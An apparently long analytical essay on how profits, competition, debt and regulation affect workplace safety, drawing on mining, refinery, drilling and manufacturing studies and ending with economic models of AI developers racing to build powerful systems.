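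Asfaw, Mark and Pana-Cryan (2012), in *Profitability and occupational injuries in U.S. underground coal mines*, came closer to studying lasting wealth. They examined 1,407 mines, which together reported about 87,000 injuries between 1992 and 2008, 317 of them fatal. They had no figures for most of the mines' costs, so they used revenue per hour worked as a stand-in for profit.

Mines with 10 percent more revenue per hour had 0.9 percent fewer injuries per hour worked. For the most serious injuries, those that killed someone or could have, the difference was 1.6 percent. The predicted rate was 14.3 injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers in the tenth of mines with the lowest revenue per hour, compared with 11.4 in the highest tenth.

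Revenue per hour depends on the price of coal and on how much each miner digs. Miners can dig more in a thick, level seam, which may also be safer to work in, so geology could explain both the higher revenue and the lower injury rate. The researchers controlled for the mining method, the mine's age, union membership and region. When they replaced revenue with tons of coal per hour, the link with the most serious injuries was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that easy digging doesn't fully explain the link with revenue.

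But Asfaw and colleagues' model does not control for the year. Injury rates fell by about 3 percent a year over the period while revenue per hour rose by 2.5 percent a year, so some of the same pattern would appear even if the two trends were unrelated. Asfaw and colleagues say that good managers or engineers might account for both high profits and low injury rates, and they do not claim that profit prevents injuries.

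The coal and metal studies can both be right. Asfaw and colleagues mostly compare rich mines with poor ones, while Charles and colleagues follow the same mine as its price rises and falls. A mine with a good seam and capable managers may be safer than its neighbours every year and still have more injuries than usual when it rushes to sell at a high price.

The cost of an accident to a mine depends on more than the price of coal. Gautam Gowrisankaran and three co-authors studied coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state, when owners can expect inspectors and courts to treat the next accident more harshly. Accidents at these mines became less frequent. Presumably, the owners had always been able to prevent some accidents, and did so once accidents became more expensive.

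### The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that made ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling, and an alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed into the pipes and shot out of an open stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. The dead had been working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had put as close as 121 feet to the equipment. Losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

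The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the disaster to decisions over many years. BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco, which had also neglected it. BP then set targets to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. Operators on the unit that exploded had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the open stack to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option.

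BP, which earned more than $15 billion in 2004, could have paid for all of this. It acknowledged in its strategy that refining could produce high returns, but it limited investment in refineries because those returns were volatile. Profits from silver may make a company's gold mine safer, but only if the company spends some of them on that mine.

The managers must also have known about the danger. In 2002 the new director of the site saw that the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study, which executives in London received, found more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in two years and warned of a major accident.

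They also received more reassuring figures. The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries such as falls and cuts, which BP treated as a sign that the plant was safe. Under the refinery's bonus scheme, controlling costs counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent, and in 2003–04 the injury rate was the only safety measure. In 2004 staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, but these seldom covered equipment or management. That year's risk report to BP's chief executive was positive about progress on safety but omitted three deaths and three major incidents at Texas City.

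A manager can reduce minor injuries within a year, and everyone can see the improvement. A new flare costs far more, and its benefit is hard to see because it prevents accidents that might otherwise have happened. Federal inspectors also concentrated on workplaces with many injuries and seldom fully inspected how refineries prevented explosions. After the disaster, they found 301 serious violations and fined BP $21 million.

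The mining studies by Charles and colleagues and by Asfaw and colleagues mostly count ordinary injuries, so they could miss the risk of a disaster. The Texas City refinery looked safe by that measure before it exploded.

Competition probably contributed too. The refinery's managers compared it with other refineries to judge its competitive position and decide where to spend money. The consultants who supplied the figures reported operating costs, staffing and output, but nothing specific to preventing explosions. A refinery that spent more on safety could therefore fall behind its rivals in these comparisons, even if the spending made explosions less likely.

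It is harder to say how much of the disaster the budget cuts caused. The Safety Board started with an explosion and worked backwards, so its report cannot show how many refineries cut spending as deeply and had no disaster. BP agreed that the accident was preventable but questioned some of the Board's preliminary comments, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. Still, several of the savings can be linked to specific failures that day, such as the missing flare and poorly trained operators. When it released its final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called for federal rules requiring oil and chemical companies to assess how mergers, job cuts and budget cuts would affect safety.

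### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP had an even more expensive accident. On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. Company officials were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.

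The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in 2011 that many of the decisions that made the blowout more likely also saved BP and its contractors time and money, intentionally or not. The rig cost BP roughly $1 million a day to operate, so the cost of each extra test was obvious.

The accident eventually cost BP about $65 billion, roughly four times its profit in 2009. An extra day of checks costing $1 million would have been worthwhile if it had reduced the chance of the disaster by as little as 1 in 65,000. People on a rig can't detect such a small change in risk, but they can see that the well is behind schedule. A large possible loss encourages caution only if the people making daily decisions can tell which decisions affect the risk.

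Federal law at the time limited an offshore operator's liability for economic damage to $75 million in most cases, on top of cleanup costs. BP waived the limit. A smaller company might have been unable to pay even if it had wanted to.

### Making Texas drillers insure themselves

Many oil and gas wells belong to small companies that can earn money from a well for years and then go bankrupt, leaving others to deal with polluted water or an abandoned hole. Shavell calls such firms judgment-proof because they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause.

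Texas changed this in 2001 by requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers set the price according to a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. If two companies each need $250,000 of cover, and insurers charge the careful one 2 percent a year and the careless one 12 percent, the careless company pays $30,000 a year. It would save $25,000 of that by becoming as trustworthy as the other, whereas before the law a clean record would have saved it nothing on insurance.

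*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared how small and large companies responded. Small companies' environmental results improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but Boomhower thinks that production may have done more harm than good.

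This is some of the clearest evidence that companies take less care when others bear the harm, because the law changed what drillers had to pay for without making oil more valuable. It also bears on Shavell's worry that such rules could drive out small operators who ought to stay in business. In Texas, much of the oil that small companies stopped producing was still produced, by owners who polluted less. Pollution therefore fell both because the remaining small companies became more careful and because some of the drilling changed hands. A study that only followed individual companies would miss the effect of the change in ownership.

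The requirement did not end the problem. The size of the bond a company must provide depends on how many wells it has. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a surge in bankruptcies that began during a long slump in oil prices and accelerated when the pandemic reduced demand. In one year, 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas, and many wells were abandoned. Virginia Palacios, who runs a group campaigning to reform the state's oil regulator, expects taxpayers to pay for plugging those wells. High prices contribute to the problem because a boom encourages companies to drill wells that they cannot afford to close properly once prices fall.

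### Two oil companies and a regulator

None of this evidence isolates the effect of competition, because the metal mines sold at a world price and the Texas law changed liability. *Regulation Games Between Government and Competing Companies* studies the question in theory by comparing two games. In one, a government decides how strictly to enforce safety rules and a single oil company decides whether to follow them. The other adds a second oil company that competes with the first in production.

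A company with a rival tolerates more risk before it complies, so the government has to regulate more strictly to get the same care. This fits Dafoe's argument that people in a close contest accept more danger. How well this describes real oil companies depends on whether one loses when another produces more. Two producers selling crude at the world price have little effect on each other's sales, but two companies bidding for the same drilling rights may feel much more pressure.

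The mining results suggest a different reason to vary enforcement. Charles and colleagues point out that a mine's incentives to cut corners change between booms and slumps, but the number of inspections and the size of fines do not. They suggest that regulators consider being stricter when demand is high. A mine regulator could do this without inside information about a company, because metal prices are public.

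## Manufacturers facing imports and tight credit

A new rival with lower prices usually leaves a firm with less money to spend on safety and less future profit to protect. Studies of a single industry can rarely separate these effects, so economists have looked across manufacturing for outside events that changed either competition or cash. Growing imports from China brought new competitors to thousands of American factories. A tax holiday and a credit crisis changed how much cash firms had without bringing in new rivals.

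### Chinese imports and injuries at American factories

*The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) uses injury records that about 172,000 US factories sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 1996 and 2007. Most of the factories had at least 40 workers.

McManus and Schaur used China's exports to eight other rich countries to pick out the growth in American imports that came from cheaper trade and more productive Chinese factories. Comparing imports directly with injuries would be misleading, because American demand can affect both. If Americans buy more furniture, imports rise, and domestic furniture workers may get hurt more often because they are rushing.

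Over five years, average import growth raised the injury rate by about 13 percent at a plant with 35 workers and about 10 percent at one with 90, but had no clear effect at plants with more than 250. (The paper gives average import growth as 128 percent, but this is a difference in logarithms and means that imports reached about 3.6 times their starting level.) Injury rates were already falling by roughly 30 percent every five years, so at most plants imports slowed the decline but did not reverse it. McManus and Schaur estimate that imports caused between 62,000 and 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year, about 7 percent of all cases in manufacturing.

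McManus and Schaur also studied the effect of a change in trade policy. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep low tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States then made the low rates permanent, which removed the threat of a sudden increase and encouraged Chinese firms to invest in exporting. The threatened increase had been much larger for some products than for others, so they compared industries that the threat had protected well with those it had not. Over the next five years, the change raised injury rates by about 6 percent at the smallest tenth of plants but had no clear effect at medium-sized or large ones.

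Their explanation is a version of the short-horizon argument, in which a firm that may soon close worries less about the later costs of an injury, such as higher insurance premiums. Suppose an injury costs a firm $10,000 a year for as long as it stays open. With an interest rate of 5 percent and a 5 percent yearly chance of closure, the present value of that cost is about $100,000. If imports raise the chance of closure to 15 percent, it falls to $50,000. In the model, managers divide their time between pushing workers to produce more and keeping them safe, so a higher risk of closure leads managers to spend more time on output and less on safety.

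The model therefore predicts that productivity will rise as safety gets worse. McManus and Schaur could not test this because their data include injuries and employment but not output. They cite research showing that Chinese imports raised productivity in European industries, but new technology and the closure of weak firms could have caused that increase without making work less safe.

Factories reported their own injuries. As at the mines, workers who fear for their jobs may hide injuries, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. If workers at a failing plant instead report more injuries because they have little to lose, the true effect would be smaller. McManus and Schaur found the same pattern when they counted only cases serious enough to keep someone off work or on restricted duties.

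The estimates also leave out plants that closed before the end of each period, where the theory predicts the worst neglect of safety. The data do not show how close any plant was to closing, so plant size is used as a proxy for that risk, although a small factory may belong to a large and healthy company. Imports reduce a plant's income, so the extra injuries may have come from a shortage of cash as much as from the expectation that the plant would close sooner.

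### Why industries could become safer anyway

In *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, Lai, Lu and Ng (2022) found that industries facing more Chinese imports between 1992 and 2011 had lower injury rates, which looks like the opposite result. They used the same eight countries to isolate the effect of Chinese imports, but compared whole industries instead of individual plants. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports was associated with about 0.9 fewer cases per 100 workers a year, or 12 percent of the average.

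Both findings can be true if imports eliminate dangerous jobs faster than safe ones. For example, an industry might have 100 metal stampers, who have 10 injuries a year, and 100 design and office workers, who have four. Its injury rate is 7 per 100 workers. If imports then close half the stamping shops, leaving 50 stampers, and the remaining shops rush to survive, the stampers' rate might rise to 11 per 100. The industry would then have 9.5 injuries a year among 150 workers, so its overall rate would fall to about 6.3 per 100 even though stamping had become more dangerous.

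Lai and colleagues found evidence of such a shift. In industries with more import competition, the share of workers in the safest fifth of occupations rose, and the share in the most dangerous fifth fell. They found no evidence that imports had made the jobs themselves safer, so their result does not show that competition led firms to take more care. Some of the dangerous work presumably moved to Chinese factories, whose injuries don't appear in American statistics.

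The industry result is also less secure than it first appears. When Lai and colleagues followed industries year by year and controlled for union membership and inspections, the link with all injuries was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the link with serious injuries was not significant. A comparison of 1991 with 2011 gave much stronger results but covered only about 90 industries. Lai and colleagues ask readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

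Their paper also gives a reason to doubt the tariff test. They found no effect in a similar test on industry data, and injury rates in the more exposed industries were already following a different path before 2001. McManus and Schaur's version allows for steady differences in trend between industries, but it would give wrong results if those trends were already changing. The estimates based on import growth are better evidence because they do not depend on what happened in 2001.

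### Tariff cuts and safety violations

Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025), in *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, found that firms facing intense competition had more violations of workplace safety standards and paid higher penalties. Poorly managed firms might both attract competitors and break rules, so the researchers used import tariff cuts as a source of competition that the firms didn't cause. Violations became significantly worse after the cuts.

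The size of the effect depended heavily on whether a firm competed by cutting costs or by selling a distinctive product. In theory, firms that compete on cost should suffer more. A firm that makes ordinary steel bolts has to match the price of imported ones, and may cut maintenance or training to do it, while a firm whose customers want its particular design can keep more of its margin. This fits Chen and Hua's distinction between having more rivals and having rivals whose products are closer substitutes.

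Islam and colleagues also found that pressure from stock analysts made the effect worse and that unions reduced it. A union can complain to a regulator or refuse dangerous work, which makes it harder for managers to cut safety spending unnoticed.

As with nuclear reactors, violations are an imperfect measure of danger because they depend on the inspectors. OSHA has sent inspectors to some workplaces because their injury rates were high, so if competition raises injuries, it may also bring more inspections. Some of the extra violations could then be old problems that nobody had looked for. A firm can also become more dangerous without breaking a rule, for example by giving tired workers more overtime.

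### Debt and sudden changes in cash

A firm can run short of money without facing new competitors. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied whether a shortage of money affects injuries at publicly traded American companies. They matched the companies' accounts to government injury records for about 25,000 workplaces between 2002 and 2009.

Companies generally don't track their safety spending, so Cohn and Wardlaw could not observe safety investment directly. The few available figures suggest it can be large. Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, or 7 percent of its total income.

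Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were about 5.6 percent higher the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. They compared each workplace with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines. If accidents had forced companies to borrow, injuries would have predicted later debt, but they did not. However, once Cohn and Wardlaw made this comparison, cash holdings and cash flow had no clear relationship with injuries, which does not fit well with the view that companies with more money are safer. They say these results are not strong evidence of cause and effect.

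For better evidence, they studied three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a one-time tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, which gave multinationals a windfall. In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due could not easily refinance it. Between 2002 and 2008 the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel to more than $130, which gave oil producers extra money to spend on their other businesses.

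Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces whose owners were affected by the event with similar workplaces whose owners were not. Across the comparisons, injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, especially at companies with high debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

Each event has a weakness as a test. Only 19 companies owned the workplaces exposed to oil prices. The credit crisis came with a recession, which affects injuries in other ways. A multinational with foreign profits may also be moving dangerous work abroad, which would lower its American injury rate whether or not it received a windfall. Cohn and Wardlaw's best defence is that each event affected different companies, so no single alternative explanation easily accounts for all three results.

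Cohn and Wardlaw's findings fit the evidence from metal mines, where Charles and colleagues found that higher prices raised injuries but extra cash alone reduced them. None of the events Cohn and Wardlaw studied raised the value of the exposed workplaces' own products, so managers had more money but no new reason to hurry. Rose's result for small airlines is similar, although her measure of profit separated the effects of money and demand less clearly.

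An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and did not follow the same workplaces over time. They add that a firm short of money may cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking any rule.

### Pressure from lenders and investors

Lenders can also push a company to cut costs. A loan agreement usually sets conditions, such as a limit on total debt, and breaking one gives the lender more power over how the company operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) studies companies in that position and finds that pressure from lenders made work less safe for ordinary employees. But companies that break loan conditions are often in trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lender's influence from the effect of that trouble.

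Managers may cut safety spending even when the company has enough money. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found more injuries at firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, which suggests that some managers reached the target by cutting costs that investors could not see. This resembles Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their financial targets. But another factor could cause both the earnings result and the injuries. For example, a rush of orders late in the year could lift earnings to the target and exhaust the workforce.

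Cohn and Wardlaw later studied private-equity buyouts with Nicole Nestoriak. They found that injury rates fell significantly after buyouts, which they attribute to relief from short-term pressure to perform. Buyouts usually add debt, so one might have expected more injuries based on the earlier evidence. Debt may therefore matter less when owners are willing to wait for profits.

### China's 2014 pollution law

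A stricter law can also leave a firm short of money. In 2014 China revised its Environmental Protection Law, and the changes took effect in January 2015. The revised law removed a cap of 1 million yuan on fines, allowed daily fines until a polluter complied, and made pollution control part of how the government judged local officials. *Dying to Survive* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether polluting firms neglected safety to cover the cost of compliance.

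They collected news reports of fatal industrial accidents in Chinese cities from 2008 to 2017, excluding coal mines. They compared heavily polluting industries with other industries in the same city, before and after the change. The polluting industries had 0.172 more accidents per city each year than the comparison predicted, an increase of about 60 percent relative to the average of 0.285.

Chen and colleagues also measure safety spending, which most of this research does not. They use the reserves that companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges report setting aside for safety. These reserves followed similar trends at heavily polluting companies and other companies until 2014, then fell at the heavy polluters relative to the others. The reserves are only a proxy for actual spending, but the fall supports the view that firms moved money from safety to pollution control.

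The 60 percent increase in accidents is less certain than it may seem. Reported accidents fell overall after 2013, as the government tightened its control of the news. If censors allowed only the worst accidents to be reported, and polluting industries had more of those, the comparison would show an increase even if none had occurred. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the less deadly accidents, and again with official records, and found similar results. But officials in the country have reasons to hide accidents, which could affect both sources.

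Their comparison between cities raises another doubt. The accident gap between polluting and other industries widened more in the 47 cities the government had chosen for stricter enforcement, and the researchers take this as support for their explanation. But the same estimates imply that accidents in polluting industries barely changed in those cities relative to the rest, falling by about 0.06 a year. The gap widened because reported accidents in the other industries fell by 0.53. Perhaps safety was improving in these cities and the law stopped polluting firms from improving as much. Stricter censorship in the big cities could also have reduced the number of accidents reported.

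Even if accidents did increase, a shortage of money may not be the only reason. The law made pollution more expensive, so even a rich company had reason to move engineers from safety to pollution control. The disruption of closing and restarting plants may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues describe a chemical plant in Xiangshui that received ten environmental penalties and had to close for four months in 2018. About six months after it reopened, it exploded and killed 78 people. Both the disruption and financial pressure may have contributed to the explosion.

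### What worker injuries reveal about disasters

The leading causes of injury in the American studies are contact with objects, falls and overexertion, and the most common results include sprains, bruises and cuts. Most of these injuries have little to do with explosions or toxic leaks. Cohn and Wardlaw describe how Alcoa, an aluminium company, set a speed limit of four miles an hour for forklifts on one factory floor. Such a rule can prevent broken legs, but it doesn't fix a faulty pressure valve. BP's Texas City refinery had a very low injury rate before it exploded.

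Disasters are too rare for these studies to count directly. If each workplace had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, Cohn and Wardlaw's main sample of about 44,000 yearly observations would contain about four. Lai and colleagues left out even ordinary workplace deaths because they were too rare. The national rate was about 0.004 deaths a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4 to 12 non-fatal cases.

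The Chinese study comes closest because it counts fatal accidents, including some disasters. The industrial accidents it lists as killing more than 60 people between 2008 and 2017 all happened in 2014 or later, including the 2015 explosion in Tianjin, which killed 173. The timing fits the argument about the pollution law, but with so few disasters it could also be chance.

A rise in injuries after a budget cut may still be a sign that the risk of an explosion has risen too, because worn equipment, poor training and long shifts can cause both. A steady injury rate is weak evidence that this risk hasn't risen, because a manager can put off the work that prevents explosions without injuring anyone that year. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that when accidents are rare, the benefits of safety spending are hard to measure, which makes the spending hard to justify to investors.

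Firms also bear more of the cost of worker injuries than of harm to outsiders. Employees can demand higher pay for dangerous work, join a union or leave. Cohn and Wardlaw found that company value was about 6 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in injury rates, although other differences between companies could explain part of this. People who live near a chemical plant can't demand higher wages for the risk they face. If firms short of money neglect worker safety even though they largely pay for the injuries, they have even less reason to protect the neighbours.

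But these studies don't always find the clearest effects at the firms that could cause the worst disasters. Imports raised injuries mainly at small factories, and cash mattered most at companies with heavy debts. A large refinery may belong to a company as profitable as BP, where extra cash would probably have little effect on safety.

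## Models of competing AI developers

Economists who model AI developers usually assume that the first firm to build a very powerful system takes most of the reward, and that a disaster would harm every firm, whichever one caused it. The first assumption makes delay far more harmful to a firm than in most of the industries described so far, where a firm that loses a week to a repair can go back to selling what it sold before. The single-firm spending model included neither assumption, since that firm's losses depended only on its own care.

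Sharing the risk of a disaster does not by itself make firms reckless. One bad reactor accident can turn voters against every nuclear company, and American operators responded by inspecting each other's plants. But they were not racing to develop a technology first. The atomic bomb projects of the Second World War involved both a shared risk and a race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that physicists on the American and German projects worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Neither country could remove this risk by stopping, because the other might still detonate a bomb. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, but he went ahead once calculations put the risk slightly below three in a million.

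The models below show what firms would do under certain assumptions, and small changes to those assumptions can reverse the result. None of the models uses data from real companies.

### Two firms and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the firm with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever level of safety the loser chose.

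A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to both. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a firm minds losing. At e = 0 a firm doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms know that they are equally capable, e is 0.5, and both choose a safety of 0.8. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If one firm cuts its safety to 0.79, it wins for certain and expects 0.79. The other then does better by going to 0.78, and so on until both reach zero and disaster is certain. Neither firm can prevent the disaster by becoming more careful on its own, because it would lose to a rival with no safety. The same happens for any e above 0, even if the firms hardly mind losing.

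A lead protects some safety. Suppose one firm's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing less than s − 0.3, so winning is worth at most about s − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard is indifferent when

s − 0.3 = s(1 − e), which gives s = 0.3/e

This matches the paper's general formula, the lead divided by e. At e = 1, the leader can maintain a safety of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At e = 0.5 it can maintain 0.6, and at 0.3 or below it can be completely safe. If the leader tried a safety of 0.7 at e = 0.5, the laggard would undercut it by choosing a safety slightly below 0.4.

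The formula gives the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win, assuming the laggard never picks a level so low that it would rather lose than win. A laggard that expected to lose anyway could choose zero without harming itself. The leader would then have to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead, whatever the value of e.

Economic value enters this model through e, which is the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing divided by the gap between the payoffs from winning and disaster. Suppose a safe win is worth $100 billion, second place is worth $40 billion and a disaster costs each firm $20 billion. Then e is 60/120, or 0.5. If first place doubles in value, e rises to 0.73 and the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.41. If instead the disaster costs each firm $500 billion, e falls to 0.1 and the leader can be completely safe. So a bigger prize for coming first makes the leader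 less careful and a worse disaster makes it more careful, but neither has any effect when the firms are tied.

Armstrong and colleagues also assign each firm a random capability between 0 and a maximum. The table uses their formulas with the maximum set at 1, so giving up all safety helps a firm as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| What each firm knows | Two firms, e = 1 | Five firms, e = 1 | Two firms, e = 0.5 | Five firms, e = 0.5 |
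|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is more likely with five firms than with two. It is least likely when firms know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a firm that can't tell whether the race is close can't count on winning it by cutting safety slightly.

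Adding firms can make disaster less likely if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each firm knows only its own capability. In that case, only firms with low capability take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when more firms are in the race.

### When two rivals are the worst number

In Polborn's model, more competitors may help for a different reason. Each firm decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any firm goes past an unknown limit, all of them suffer a disaster. Each firm's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster. If there isn't, a firm that wins gets a positive prize and a firm that doesn't win gets 0.

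A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its looseness raised to a power. This exponent determines how decisive a small advantage is. When it is near zero, all firms have about the same chance whatever they do, and when it is very high, the loosest firm almost always wins. The exponent is close to what Dafoe calls competitive pressure.

All the firms end up with equally lax safety standards, even if some care much more about winning than others. The least careful firm alone determines the risk, so a firm with stricter standards makes nobody safer and can improve its chances of winning by relaxing them. The shared standard therefore depends entirely on the firm that values winning most.

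If the risk of disaster rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula gives these probabilities for the safest outcome that the firms can sustain:

| Firms | Value of the prize (disaster costs 1) | Power | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 30 | 42% |

In the model, a tenfold increase in the prize raises the risk of disaster about fivefold. Making small advantages more decisive raises the risk even more, even though the harm from a disaster is still ten times the value of the prize. Every firm being completely reckless is also always an equilibrium, meaning that no firm could gain by becoming more careful on its own.

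A single developer would be safer than two, but adding a third reduces the risk slightly. With more firms competing, relaxing safety a little is less likely to decide who wins, while dying in the disaster is just as bad however many others die. Polborn proves that two is the worst number only if the prize is worth no more than the loss from the disaster.

The formula is based only on whether a firm would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly. With ten firms, a prize of 0.1 and a power of 3, it gives a risk of 2.6 percent, but at that level a firm would gain by making its restrictions twice as loose. The lowest risk that ten firms could sustain is about 3.4 percent. This is still well below the risk with two firms, so Polborn's conclusion holds in this example.

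### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Firms in the 2025 model give up nothing directly by showing restraint, but in the 2026 model each firm has to divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

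That comparison holds total resources fixed, which is reasonable if every new AI company takes money and engineers from existing ones. If new companies attract investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, the industry's total resources grow, and the effect of entry also depends on what firms do with the additional money.

When there are too many firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose a safe AGI would be worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, while a disaster would cost each of them $200 billion. If the chance of disaster is 40 percent, a firm's expected loss is $20 billion if it builds AGI and $80 billion if its rival does. A firm that thinks AGI is coming anyway would therefore rather build it itself, although both firms would prefer that nobody did. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda told UChicago Harris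 (2026), their university's public policy school, that this could explain why some AI executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology.

Making the disaster worse doesn't change this choice, because a firm faces the same expected loss from the disaster whether or not it builds AGI. If the disaster would cost each firm $2 trillion, building AGI means an expected loss of $740 billion and watching others build it means an expected loss of $800 billion, so building is still better by $60 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same result in a model of when to deploy AGI.

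The cancellation depends on the firm being unable to change the risk. Each percentage point of risk of a $2 trillion disaster is worth $20 billion, so the firm would have reason to stay out if that lowered the chance of disaster by more than three points. A firm far behind the leaders probably has little influence on the overall risk, but one of two leading firms might have a great deal, especially if its rival is hurrying only because of the competition.

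### Two conditions for money to buy safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make disaster less likely when AGI arrives if there are few firms, but more likely if there are many. The effect on disaster risk reverses at exactly the number of firms at which building AGI stops being worthwhile. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends part of any new money on safety to protect that gain, while a firm racing only to avoid losing to someone else has less to protect.

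Dziuda concludes that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain may sometimes be a better government policy than taxing or restricting resources, because the remaining competitors could then work on both safety and capability.

A second condition concerns the technology. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when compute, the processing power used to develop AI, becomes cheaper. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If X_p is the compute it spends on performance and X_s the compute it spends on safety, then

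performance = B · X_p^β

safety = A · X_s^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, while α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. θ describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2 raised to the power α − θβ. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a firm starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling its compute raises that chance to 91.5 percent. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 86.4 percent, even though the firm uses twice as much compute for safety. The firm would have to give safety a larger share of its compute to keep its chance at 90 percent.

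Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when two identical firms compete. Cheaper compute makes disaster less likely only if α is greater than θβ, meaning that additional compute improves safety more than the extra performance reduces it. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its equations and main result are consistent with each other.) They find equilibria numerically and do not prove the result in general.

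These two conditions come close to stating exactly when a more valuable AI industry would be safer. The idea that value improves safety assumes that value brings in money and that money makes AI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show how few competitors there must be for extra money to improve safety, and Jensen and colleagues show how well safety work must scale. Each condition is exact only in its own model, and either might change if someone combined the models.

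A more valuable industry also offers a bigger prize, which can undo the benefit of the money. Jensen and colleagues set the prize at 1, so a firm's expected payoff is

(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) − (price of compute × amount bought)

Making the prize ten times larger has the same effect on the firm's choices as cutting both the price of compute and the cost of disaster to a tenth. Cheaper compute improves safety if α is greater than θβ. But the lower relative cost of disaster gives the firm less reason to be careful, unless the damage it would suffer grows with the prize. Both effects appeared in the metal mines, where money from a sister mine reduced injuries and a higher price for a mine's own metal increased them.

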